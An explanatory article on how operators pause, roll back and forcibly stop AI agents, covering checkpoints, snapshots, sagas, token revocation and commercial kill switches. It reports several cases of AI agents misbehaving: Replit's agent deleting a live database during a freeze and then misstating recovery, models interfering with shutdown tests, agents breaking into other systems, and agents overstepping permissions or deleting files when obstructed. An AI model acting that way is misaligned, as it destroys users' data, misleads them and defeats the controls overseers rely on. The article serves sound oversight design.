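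But a task that started but didn't finish does run again, so an emergency stop that kills the harness after it makes a payment but before it records it can still cause a second payment. An idempotency key prevents this by giving the request a reference number, which lets the bank recognise the second request as a repeat. The bank has to support these keys, and the harness has to save the key before it sends the first request.

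The amount of progress lost in an emergency stop also depends on how often the framework saves. In LangGraph's fastest mode, it saves only when a run ends, fails or waits for a person, so a killed process loses all progress since the run began. The safest mode saves the result of each step before the next one starts, which slows the agent a little. An agent that makes payments should use the safest mode, because an operator who begins with a pause may still have to switch to an emergency stop.

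An accurate checkpoint can still be out of date by the time an agent resumes. LangChain describes durable execution as a way to resume "exactly where it left off", even a week later, but during that week a supplier can change a price or a colleague may pay an invoice by hand. Neither change produces an error when the agent resumes. An expired token is a smaller problem because the call fails and somebody notices.

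The stored results that prevent double payments can also leave a resumed agent working from old data. If the agent looked up a price on Friday and resumes on Monday, it will use Friday's price. The resuming state should therefore reuse the stored results of actions, such as payments, but repeat lookups, such as the price check. Before changing a record, the harness should also check whether anyone has edited it since the checkpoint, and pass any conflict to a person.

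### Pausing two agents together

Even if every vendor saves a perfect checkpoint of its own agent, the company can end up with two lorries for one order. Suppose vendor C's agent has just booked a carrier for order 57 and sent a confirmation. Before the confirmation arrives, the operator pauses the purchasing agent, whose checkpoint lists the order as waiting for a carrier. A few seconds later the operator pauses vendor C's agent, whose checkpoint lists the confirmation as sent. The confirmation reaches the purchasing agent's paused harness, which isn't accepting messages, and is lost. After both agents resume, the purchasing agent waits, concludes that the request failed and asks for a carrier again.

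Pausing vendor C's agent first doesn't help, because the purchasing agent keeps running, gets no answers and may hand the delivery to somebody else. Pausing both at the same instant would also fail, because the confirmation would be in transit and neither checkpoint would include it.

In 1985 the computer scientists K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published an algorithm that solves this problem by recording the messages in transit as well as the participants. It uses a marker, a special message that separates everything sent before the snapshot from everything sent after it. With the confirmation for order 57 on its way, the algorithm works like this:

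1. The purchasing agent's harness records its own state: "order 57, waiting for a carrier". It immediately sends a marker to vendor C's agent and begins to record every message that arrives from there.
2. The confirmation arrives. Vendor C's marker hasn't arrived yet, so the harness saves the confirmation as a message that was in transit.
3. The first marker reaches vendor C's agent. Its harness records its own state, "order 57, carrier booked, confirmation sent", notes that nothing was in transit towards it, and sends a marker back.
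4. That marker reaches the purchasing agent's harness, which stops recording. The snapshot is complete.

The snapshot contains both states and the confirmation. When the agents resume, the purchasing agent first receives the saved confirmation and marks order 57 as booked, so it has no reason to ask again.

Chandy and Lamport designed the algorithm to record a system that keeps running. To turn it into a pause, each agent must stop taking new actions once it has recorded its state, while its harness continues to receive and save messages until the last marker arrives. With more agents, each one sends a marker to every agent it can send messages to and waits for a marker from every agent that can send messages to it. (A complete snapshot still doesn't prove that every agent has halted, which needs its own check.)

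The algorithm assumes that messages between two participants arrive in the order they were sent and that none are lost. Separate web requests don't guarantee this. If the purchasing agent sends order 58 and then a marker, and the marker arrives first, vendor C's checkpoint will omit the order while the purchasing agent's checkpoint lists it as sent. Numbering the messages would let vendor C's harness detect the gap and wait for the missing order.

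Every participant also has to cooperate, and bank D is unlikely to add markers to its payment system for one customer. So the company has to treat the bank as part of the outside world and compare the agent's records with the account before the agent resumes. Vendors A and C could exchange markers, but they would have to agree on a format themselves, because Wu finds no standard protocol for suspending an agent's tasks or returning to the last known safe state.

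## What can a forced rollback undo?

The operator has stopped the purchasing agent, but the orders and payments it made this morning still stand. Vendor A's console has a button marked "Roll back". What it does depends on the vendor, because people use the word for three different operations:

- restoring the agent's memory, meaning its conversation, task list and working files, to an earlier checkpoint;
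- restoring data that the company controls, such as its own order database, to an earlier state;
- offsetting effects in other organisations, for example by asking a supplier for a refund.

A rollback button may undo only some of an agent's changes. Replit is a service on which people build apps with an AI agent. Its guide *Data recovery* describes a checkpoint rollback that restores the app's files, the agent's memory and the development database, which developers use for testing. The rollback does not change the production database, which holds the live app's data and has its own restore command.

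Restoring only the agent's memory can make matters worse, because the agent forgets any payment it has made since the checkpoint and may make it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, lists such duplicate side effects as one way these agents fail.

Restoring a database, by contrast, can undo too much. Replit's production restore replaces all the live data with the data from a chosen second. If the company restored its order database this way, it would lose every change that staff had made since that second, along with the agent's entries. After a restore, Replit's users can go back further but not forward again, so someone who enters too early a time by mistake can't then restore to a later one.

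Neither kind of restore gets money back from a supplier.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

How much a rollback can achieve depends on the action.

| Kind of action | Example | What remains after a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible: the company can restore the earlier state itself | A change to a budget in its own records | Nothing, if nobody has relied on the changed budget |
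| Compensable: a new action can offset the old one, often with another party's help | A settled payment that the supplier agrees to refund | Fees, lost time and two entries on the bank statement |
| Irreversible: no later action can adequately offset it | An email that reveals confidential prices | The whole effect, once somebody has read it |

An action can move down this table as time passes. A payment is reversible while it waits in the company's own queue. After it settles, it is compensable if the supplier will refund it, but irreversible if the supplier is a fraudster who has emptied the account. Designers therefore can't classify an action by tool name alone. *POLAR* (2026), a research system that assesses an agent's actions before they run, uses a graded reversibility score instead of a yes or no.

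### Sagas: undoing a job step by step

For compensable actions, most designs borrow from a paper that the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published in 1987. A database can normally treat a job as a transaction, which means that it makes all the changes or none of them. This works badly for jobs that take hours, because other users have to wait or base their work on changes that may yet disappear. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which divides the job into small transactions. Each one takes effect as soon as it finishes, and each has a compensation. If the job fails after step *k*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

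T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

Here T is a step and C is its compensation. Suppose the purchasing agent placed three orders, paid two invoices and sent one email before the operator stopped it.

| Step | Action | Compensation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order £200 of labels | Cancel the order | The supplier refuses because the labels have left |
| 2 | Order £900 of cartons | Cancel the order | Cancelled |
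| 3 | Pay £900 for the cartons | Ask for a refund | The supplier returns £810 and keeps a £90 fee |
| 4 | Order £500 of tape | Cancel the order | Cancelled |
| 5 | Pay £500 for the tape | Recall the payment | Bank D hasn't settled it and returns £500 |
| 6 | Tell the old supplier that the company is leaving | Send a correction | The supplier has read both emails |

The rollback starts with the email and works up the table. Later steps often depend on earlier ones, so undoing an earlier step first can make a later one impossible to undo. If the company cancelled the cartons before asking for its money back, the supplier's system might close the order and reject a refund request for it.

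The company's result is about as good as a rollback across several organisations gets. It gets back £1,310 of the £1,400 it paid, but still owes £200 for labels it may not want. The old supplier also knows that the company nearly left, which may come up at the next price negotiation.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollback program that ends with an error report when a compensation fails. If the carton supplier had refused the refund, this program would have left the orders for both cartons and labels in place. Keeping the carton order is sensible, because cancelling it without a refund could leave the company with neither the goods nor the money. But the labels have nothing to do with the cartons, so the program should still try to cancel them. A better rule is to hold back only the compensations that depend on the failed one.

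The operator then needs a list of what is left. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, label the outcome of each effect. Under their scheme, the cancelled orders and the recalled £500 would count as clean. The labels and the £90 fee would count as unresolved, and the email as leaked, meaning that an irreversible effect got out before the decision to abort. A single message saying "rollback complete" would hide all of this. (Who must repair what remains is partly a legal question, which a later section covers.)

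A person may also have changed a record since the agent last edited it. Suppose a colleague added £300 of cartons to the agent's £900 order at noon, for a customer who needs them on Friday. Cancelling the order would cancel those cartons too. The harness should check for later edits before it rolls anything back, as it should when an agent resumes. To do this, it needs a saved copy of each record as the agent left it. A person can then reduce the order by £900 and keep the colleague's cartons.

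Other agents cause the same difficulty, but faster. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with others whose actions have interleaved with it. If vendor C's agent has put the cartons on a lorry with another customer's goods, it can't cancel the lorry without disrupting that customer's delivery.

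### When the operator presses the button twice

Suppose the operator presses "Roll back", the screen freezes, and the operator presses again. If both commands run, the carton supplier receives two requests for a £900 refund and may pay both.

A rollback should therefore be idempotent, which means that receiving the command a second time changes nothing. Some compensations are already idempotent, such as cancelling an order. "Reduce the order by 100 boxes" is not, because repeating the command removes another 100.

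The idempotency keys that prevent double payments can also prevent double refunds, but designers have to choose the key carefully. If each press of the button generates a new key and two managers press it, the supplier will treat their requests as separate. It is safer to derive the key from the original action, such as "refund of the payment in step 3", so that both requests carry the same key. If a supplier doesn't support keys, the harness should check for an existing refund before it asks for one.

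The keys also have to survive a crash and be available to every program that might send the request. Mohammadi and colleagues claim protection against duplicates only within one running process, not across several machines. But rolling back the purchasing agent's work would involve at least four companies.

### Why the log must lie outside the agent

A rollback can compensate only for recorded actions. The agent's memory is a poor place for the record, because restoring that memory to a checkpoint would erase all the later entries, which the rollback needs. A model's summary of what it did may also be wrong.

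In RAC, code between the agent and its tools writes an entry marked "pending" to a permanent log before each tool runs, then changes it to "completed" or "failed" afterwards. If the harness crashes halfway through a payment, the entry stays "pending", and staff know to check that payment with bank D. The rollback runs from this log, independently of the agent's own error handling.

*SAFEFLOW* (2025), another research design, adds a unique number, a time, a source and a destination to each entry. The survey of agents with lasting memory recommends adding a link from each effect to the records that justified it. If the company learns on Thursday that somebody forged a supplier's bank details, it can use these links to find every payment that used those details.

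Even a perfect log at vendor A would include the request to vendor C's agent but not the carriers the agent then booked. To undo those bookings, the company also needs vendor C's log or a rollback command that vendor C will accept.

Because an emergency stop revokes the agent's credentials, the rollback program also needs its own credential, preferably one that allows cancellations and refund requests but no new purchases. Researchers seem to have neglected this case. *Always-On Agents* reports that no work in its sample measured the rollback of a tool's effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

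### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's agent gave a user false information about whether he could recover his data. Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had spent nine days building an app with the agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database during a freeze on changes. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin's instructions had included eleven warnings in capital letters.

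On 18 July Lemkin wrote on X that Replit had said a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He added, as quoted by LatestLY, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." According to SaaStr's account, the false information came from the agent and nearly prevented the recovery.

Later reports differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article reproduced in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin's own post is the best evidence that the ordinary rollback function worked.

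Replit had already documented, correctly, that rollback covered database changes as well as code. The Stack quoted this from a quick-start guide, in a report that was scornful of Lemkin. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the company had backups and a one-click restore.

SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and trying to conceal the deletion. But it also says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which would explain a wrong answer about recovery without any intent to deceive. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't settle whether the agent meant to deceive. The cause matters little to an operator, because the agent's statement was false either way and could be checked by consulting the documentation or trying the restore.

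Replit's checkpoint rollback covered the app's live data in 2025, but it no longer does. At the time of the incident, the app used one database for both testing and live data. Replit responded by separating the two, and its *Development and production* says that changes in development no longer directly modify live data. Recovering live data now requires the separate production restore, which reaches back seven days by default. Users can shorten that window or switch it off.

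The deletion was also easy to undo because all the lost data was on one vendor's platform. If the agent had also emailed the 1,206 executives, no restore could have recalled the messages.

### Research systems for undoing an agent's work

Researchers have proposed undo functions for agents since at least 2024, when Patil and colleagues argued for one in *GoEX*. Few systems have one. *Always-On Agents* found some rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it examined, and Wu calls rollback for agents "highly immature".

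SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to agents. As Perera and colleagues describe it, a language model writes a plan, a person checks it, and a model turns it into code with a compensation for each operation. If a step fails, the compensations run in reverse order. According to *POLAR*, STRATUS has a dedicated undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions, from which it takes the latest first. STRATUS works in short transactions and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse each one.

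Perera and colleagues object that SagaLLM relies on a model to choose each compensation and find its inputs, and models make mistakes. Their system, RAC, uses ordinary code to carry out the rollback. A tool's developer can declare that, say, "cancel flight" reverses "book flight", and RAC uses a model only if no such declaration exists. However, most of their tests used a model to match the pairs.

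In the most relevant test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. Each system had three attempts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. RAC cancelled both bookings in two attempts and SagaLLM in one. A standard LangGraph agent never did, with or without instructions on how to recover. When Perera and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four set-ups failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but twelve failures out of twelve suggest that a stronger model won't solve the problem by itself.

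Automated undo can also reverse far too much. In another test, without limits on cost or repetition, SagaLLM ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations over ten rounds of replanning. This result needs great caution because Perera and colleagues tested their own modified version of SagaLLM, after the published code failed to run and its developers didn't reply. Still, if each unnecessary cancellation cost the purchasing company a fee, even a tiny fraction of 34,000 would be expensive.

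When RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it makes the dangerous assumption that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. No tool can unsend an email, so in the purchasing example RAC could skip step 6 and report a successful rollback. It would be safer to treat any tool without a known compensation as irreversible until a person has checked it.

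Rollback can be very fast when the software controls the data. *Cordon* (2026), a system that stages an agent's changes before making them final, reports a median rollback time of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials on file changes, with no language model involved. But a supplier can take days to refund a payment, however fast vendor A's software is.

### Can delay keep an action reversible?

Files are easy to restore, but it is hard to recover money sent to a fraudster or undo the leak of a price list, so a sceptic could say that rollback works only for actions that hardly matter. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a failed task as one whose effects the system reverses or compensates until no invalid side effects remain. Nobody can meet that standard once a stranger has read a confidential email.

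People's beliefs are even harder to reverse. *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop*, an essay on agents in human resources, gives the example of a manager who reads a promotion recommendation based on incomplete data. The company can delete the recommendation, but the manager will still remember it at the next meeting.

The objection is right about effects that have already reached somebody. But many consequential actions don't have to reach anybody immediately, and designers can use the delay to let a rollback cancel them.

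Atomix does this by staging actions. It runs reversible actions immediately and keeps a compensating action ready for each, but holds emails and transfers until the whole group of actions has succeeded. If the group fails, Atomix discards the held actions and runs the compensating actions for those already completed. For the purchasing agent, the two payments and the email would wait while the agent placed its three orders. If an operator stopped the agent before the payments and email were released, only the orders would need to be cancelled.

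Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 runs in which something went wrong and an email should not have gone out. They compared Atomix with their own versions of other methods.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Two other methods that hold back emails also sent none once developers had adapted them to the email tool, so the advantage comes from holding the email back and isn't unique to Atomix. In a separate test, in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix finished 17 of 30 shop-service tasks cleanly, against 16 for restoring a checkpoint and trying again, which is no real difference. Staging is worthwhile mainly for actions that nobody can undo, and the last row of the table shows how important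 it is to identify them correctly.

Staging alone won't stop a payment to the fraudulent supplier if every order and payment request goes through without an error. Atomix releases the payments once the group of actions has succeeded technically, and it doesn't assess whether the purchase was a good idea unless the company adds its own check.

A fixed delay covers that case. Suppose the company holds every payment for 30 minutes and the agent requests one every 10 seconds. Then 180 payments are waiting at any time, and the operator can cancel them all without anyone else's consent. If the operator notices the problem after 20 minutes, none of the 120 bad payments has gone out. After two hours, the agent has requested 720 payments and 540 have gone out. In general, if a hold lasts *H* and the operator takes a longer time *T* to notice, the company can still cancel *H*/*T* of the payments, which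 is a quarter in the two-hour example.

The hold should therefore last at least as long as people usually take to notice a mistake. For an invoice due in 30 days, a one-day hold does almost no harm. For the lorry with frozen food, even an hour may be too long. Delay also doesn't work when the agent needs the real result to continue. Atomix gives the agent an acknowledgement that its email is queued, but if the agent is asking a supplier for a price, it can't compare offers until the email has gone out and the supplier has answered.

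Escrow suits a new supplier who won't ship without some assurance of payment. A third party holds the money until the goods arrive, so the supplier knows the money exists and the company can recover it if they don't. The third party charges for this, and the supplier and the company have to agree beforehand on what counts as delivery.

All these methods end with a release, which can itself go wrong. If two irreversible actions are released one after the other and the second fails, the first can't be undone. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that software above the tools can't prevent this, because the banks and email servers would have to support a joint commitment themselves. The company should therefore release the payment before the email that announces it, so that nobody receives a false announcement if the payment fails.

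Confidential information remains the hardest case, because an escrow agent cannot undo the disclosure once a competitor has read a price list. A hold on outgoing email helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, so an approval gate is better protection for emails that contain confidential information.

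## Where can a stop be enforced, and how fast does it take effect?

Holding every payment for 30 minutes gives the purchasing agent's operator time to notice a mistake, but someone still has to stop the agent. The stop command has to act on a particular component, and there are seven candidates.

| Where | Who controls it | What it stops | What can keep running | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
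| Typed instruction | Anyone who can write to the agent | Whatever the model agrees to drop | Everything | Nothing |
| Harness | Vendor A | New requests to tools | Programs the harness has started; delegated work | The agent's unfinished tasks |
| Tool gateway | The company, or a supplier it chooses | Every request that passes through the gateway | Requests that take another route | Other agents, if the block is too broad |
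| Credentials | Bank D, or the company's identity service | New payments, once the bank applies the change | Orders, emails and deliveries | Staff and programs that share the credential |
| Network | Vendor A | Traffic in and out of the sandbox | Work inside the sandbox; work at other companies | Logs that use the same connection |
| Hosted model | Vendor B | New replies | Requests the harness already holds | Every agent on the same key or model |
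| Computing hardware | Whoever runs the servers | Every program on the machine | Copies on other machines; delegated work | Other customers on the same machine |

### From the chat box to the chips

Typing "stop" often works, but the model reads the message only when the harness next calls it, so a payment in progress continues. During long tasks, harnesses also often shorten the older parts of a conversation to fit the model's limits, and the NCSC warns, as Turner reports, that important constraints could get lost in the process. If the operator types "never pay this supplier" at nine, it may be gone by noon. Enforcement must not rely on the agent's cooperation, because models in tests have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down, as Macao News' *ChatGPT’s latest model refused an order to shut itself down* (2025) reported of one.

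The harness is the first component that can block the model's requests. Killing it may leave programs it started still running, such as a script that works through a list of invoices. NVIDIA describes operating system controls that cover every process in a sandbox, however it was started. A stop applied there would also halt the script, but in the example only vendor A could apply it.

A tool gateway is a service that every request from the harness to a tool has to pass through. The company can run one itself, so it can stop payments without vendor A's help. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take. A gateway that reads each request can check individual actions, so it can refuse payments to the unknown supplier and let the electricity bill through.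 It can't stop requests that bypass it, so the company should make sure the harness has no direct route to bank D.

If staff and an agent share a credential, revoking it would lock the staff out too. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, adds that when something odd happens, separate identities let staff tell which agent did it and switch that one off.

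Vendor A controls the network around the harness, since the agent runs on its servers. The company's own firewall only carries the browser window. The NCSC grades network access in four levels, which Heaton spells out:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only destinations on an approved list.
3. It can reach only the service that hosts its model.
4. It can reach nothing outside, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

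The purchasing agent has to contact bank D and vendor C, so it belongs on level 2. An operator could have vendor A drop it to level 3, which would block payments and orders but still let the model answer questions about what it had done. Staff should check its answers against the logs. On level 4, the operator can't cut a connection to the model because there isn't one, and would have to kill the process or shut down the machine. However, an agent on that level can't reach a bank either.

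A network block has to cover connections that are already open, because some firewall rules apply only to new ones and a harness may send many payments over a single open connection. Logs should travel by a separate route, or the block will cut them off too and the operator won't be able to see what the agent is doing. The NCSC advises organisations to separate the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An operator can then cut off one of them and keep the others working.

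Cutting off the hosted model stops the agent from choosing new actions. But if the model's last reply contained 20 payment requests, the harness may take another 200 seconds to carry them out. Some harnesses also switch to a second model when the first is unavailable, so the agent continues after a few seconds' delay. If vendor A uses one key to access vendor B's model for all its customers, revoking that key stops all of those customers' agents.

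Two organisations have used this enforcement point on models they were developing or testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. The company later restored limited access, with more monitoring and more control for users. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, detected unauthorised activity by agents in its own tests. According to Pinsent Masons, the institute ended the tests and quarantined the affected environments. Later that day it disabled access to the models for all users, presumably including people whose work was unrelated to the incident.

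Switching off the hardware does not stop an agent if its service is designed to survive broken servers, because the service will restart the harness on another machine. Large AI systems run across many computers, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) concludes that no single switch can turn them off. The side effects of cutting power depend on how the vendor has arranged its machines. Turner describes a second NCSC scale for this arrangement, which runs from an agent that shares a computer with other workloads, without isolation, to one on dedicated hardware. On a shared machine, cutting the power also ends other customers' programs.

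In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid operating licence, so that withdrawing the licence would cut off an AI system's computing power. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but the think tank itself says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. Withdrawing a licence might help a government facing a dangerous model, but it is far too broad a measure for the purchasing company, because the chips that run vendor B's model serve many customers at once.

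An enforcement point close to the effect is generally the most reliable, because it works however the request arrives. Bank D can refuse a payment from the harness, a leftover script or a thief with a copy of the token, but it can refuse only payments. Points closer to the model cover more kinds of action, but less reliably. For the unknown supplier, the operator should first block payments at the gateway or the bank, then halt the harness, and then deal with vendor C's agent.

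### What stop latency consists of

Stop latency has three parts:

stop latency = delivery + enforcement + completion

Delivery is the time the command takes to reach the enforcement point. Enforcement is the time the enforcement point then takes to start refusing new actions. Completion is the time actions in progress take to finish.

Suppose vendor A's harness checks for a stop command every 15 seconds, rejects new requests as soon as it finds one, and takes up to 10 seconds to finish a payment. A stop could then take up to 25 seconds to take effect, and two or three payments could go through in that time. Vendor A can shorten the wait for the command by having the console send it straight to the harness. That wouldn't shorten the time needed to finish a payment, which depends on how much work each operation contains.

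Stop latency doesn't include the time before the command, when somebody has to detect the problem and decide to act. If the operator takes 20 minutes to notice the unknown supplier and 5 minutes to decide, and then cancels a credential that keeps working for 10 minutes, the total delay is 35 minutes, of which stop latency covers only the last 10.

| Stage | Time | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 minutes | 120 |
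| Decision | 5 minutes | 30 |
| Stop latency | 10 minutes | 60 |
| Total | 35 minutes | 210 |

Cutting the stop latency to almost nothing would prevent about 59 of the 210 payments, and halving the detection time would prevent 60.

Decisions are slow when nobody knows who may make them, or when the person with that authority is afraid of being wrong. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a software security company, says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone has to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". OpenAI rewrote its own procedure after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that an automated monitor now alerts staff to apparently dangerous activity, which they must pause unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. In that time, the purchasing agent could make up to 180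 payments. Still, the rule is right to require a pause when staff remain in doubt. OpenAI says it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

### Why a cancelled credential can still pay

The 10 minutes in the table come from the way many services check credentials. Suppose the harness uses the company's main credential to obtain an access token, a temporary pass, from bank D's authorisation server. It then attaches the token to each payment instead of the main credential. When the token expires, the harness asks for another.

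Many tokens are self-contained, which means they hold the agent's identity, permissions and expiry time, and carry the authorisation server's digital signature. The bank's payment service checks the signature and expiry time without contacting any other system. This is fast and works even when the authorisation server is down, but the payment service cannot detect that someone cancelled the token two minutes ago.

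If the token is valid for 600 seconds and the operator cancels it just after the server issues it, the agent can make up to 60 more payments. If the operator cancels it at a random moment while the token is valid, the average is 30. Companies and their banks have four ways to reduce that number.

The simplest option is a shorter expiry time. A token valid for 60 seconds, which is a form of lease, permits up to six more payments but requires ten times as many requests for new tokens. The NCSC recommends the shortest viable lifetime. Expiry helps only if the operator also blocks renewal, so that the server refuses to issue the next token.

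Another is revocation, which cancels a token before it expires. OAuth, the most common standard for giving programs access to accounts, lets a program ask the authorisation server to do this. The server can then refuse any renewal based on that token. But a payment service that checks only signatures will accept the cancelled token until it expires, so revocation alone may not prevent any of the 60 payments.

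Introspection closes that gap by having the payment service check with the authorisation server, on every call, that the token is still active. After a cancellation, at most the payment in progress goes through. One extra message every 10 seconds adds little load for the purchasing agent, but a service that handles thousands of calls a second may reuse each answer for a while to reduce the load. If bank D reuses answers for 30 seconds, up to three more payments go out after a cancellation. When the authorisation server doesn't respond, the bank has to either refuse every payment, including the payroll, or accept payments unchecked. The company can't make these choices for the bank, so it needs to ask about them before it connects an agent.

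Introspection works when a service can question the server that issued the token. An agent that spans several companies may have sessions at all of them, and the operator would like to end them together. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, which publishes specifications for digital identity, was written for this kind of problem. In the example it would work as follows:

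1. Vendor A, vendor C and bank D agree in advance to receive security events from the company's identity service.
2. The operator disables the purchasing agent in the identity service.
3. The identity service sends each company a signed event, which states that it has revoked the agent's session.
4. Each company checks the signature, finds the agent's sessions in its own system and ends them.

The framework standardises the message, but each recipient decides how to respond. Bank D could receive the event and only log it. A company that never signed up receives nothing. Recipients can also collect events at intervals, and if the bank does so once a minute, six more payments can go out before it receives the event. The event has to identify the agent in a form that the recipient recognises. If vendor C knows only the purchasing company's account, it may end the warehouse staff's sessions too.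 Even if vendor C handles the event correctly, that doesn't recall the deliveries its agent already has.

Microsoft's Entra identity service applies a similar idea, called continuous access evaluation, to sign-ins at some of Microsoft's own services. Microsoft has warned in its documentation that a cancellation can take up to 15 minutes to spread, enough time for the purchasing agent to make 90 payments. Tokens for participating services can last as long as 28 hours, because those services no longer rely on expiry alone. That is reasonable if the cancellation events arrive, but if one is lost, the cancelled token could keep working for up to 28 hours instead of one.

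If bank D offers nothing better than a ten-minute token, the company can still avoid most of the 60 payments by having a proxy add the credentials, as the NCSC suggests and Anthropic's hosted service does. The operator can then tell the proxy to stop adding the token. The token remains valid at the bank for another ten minutes, but no payment carries it. This works only if the proxy holds the only copy of the token.

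### What commercial kill switches stop

Several companies now sell a "kill switch" for agents. These products enforce the stop at different points, and a buyer can't tell which from the name.

Okta, which sells identity management, includes a kill switch in its product Okta for AI Agents. According to Okta's support page, the kill switch is a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorisation server. After that, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them.

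Suppose bank D accepted tokens issued this way that lasted 600 seconds, and each of the three steps took 20 seconds. The agent could get a fresh token just before the last step finished, and so make up to 66 payments after the operator's first click. Disabling the authorisation server would also cut off other programs that get their tokens from it, which is a good reason to give agents their own server.

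Nothing in the product triggers the switch automatically. Automatic triggers based on an agent's behaviour are on Okta's roadmap, but no current release has them, according to a June 2026 copy of the support page. Okta tells customers who need a near-real-time response to set up alerts in their security monitoring and keep written instructions for the manual steps.

CrowdStrike, a security company whose software runs on its customers' computers, enforces a stop on the machine where the agent runs. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, its AI Kill Switch lets a security team terminate an agent, block it from relaunching and cut off its access to the company's network. Blocking relaunch matters because some harnesses restart themselves after a crash. The switch is part of a platform called Falcon Guardian, which also discovers agents on Windows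 and macOS machines, including unapproved ones.

CrowdStrike's announcement of the platform calls the endpoint, the computer an agent runs on, "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility". This is fair for a programming agent on an employee's laptop. But the purchasing agent runs on vendor A's servers, where the company presumably can't install CrowdStrike's software, and none of the three functions cancels a token at bank D. CrowdStrike says Guardian's protection extends to the cloud, business software and the browser, so the platform may monitor more of such an agent's activity than the switch can stop. CrowdStrike has also announced a gateway for AI traffic, which would suit this agent better, but Verdict says the product "will provide" it.

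Salesforce's MuleSoft, which connects business systems, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. At least on paper, it comes closest to what the operator of the purchasing agent needs. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The operator could therefore stop one doubtful payment without losing the afternoon's work. The switch presumably works only on connections that run through MuleSoft, so it would not stop the harness from paying bank D directly.

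None of the three alone would stop everything in the example. The company could combine them, with one product for the laptops, another for the tokens and a gateway for the traffic, but the operator would then have to work through three consoles, and more payments would go through in the meantime.

### Do stops come too late?

By the time the operator in the example gives the command, the agent has made 150 of the 210 payments. One could conclude that companies should spend their money elsewhere. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, a cybersecurity company, told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in an NCSC statement on recent incidents that relying on detection after the fact won't be enough.

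The security company Check Point has a more specific objection, according to the Finnish outlet ETN. In Check Point's view, most trouble comes from agents that pursue their task too stubbornly, without any attacker. When such an agent meets an obstacle, it uses a tool it shouldn't, deletes files or fetches data it has no permission to access. Shutting it down also ends useful work, such as a half-finished software migration or a customer's request. If security software interrupts people too often, they will find ways around it.

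Check Point proposes steering instead. Software compares each action the agent plans with the original task, allows safe actions, and blocks dangerous ones while offering a safe alternative. If the purchasing agent couldn't open a supplier's price list and tried to use a colleague's saved login, the software would block the login and suggest emailing the supplier. In Check Point's experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no protection. These were research experiments by a company that sells security products, so others should repeat them before anyone relies on the result.

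Fixed limits are cruder than steering but easier to trust. If bank D accepts at most 12 payments in any hour to suppliers the company has never paid before, at most 12 payments reach the unknown supplier in the 35 minutes of the example, instead of 210. A faster stop could not reduce the number as much. The simplest limit is to use ordinary software instead of an agent where it will do, such as a standing order to pay the rent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, produced by six agencies, recommends considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, since these may carry less risk.

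So the objection is right about priorities. It doesn't follow that a company can do without a stop. With the limit in place, an agent that nobody stops between six on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning can still make 744 payments to new suppliers, because the limit slows the loss and never ends it. (The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved themselves.)

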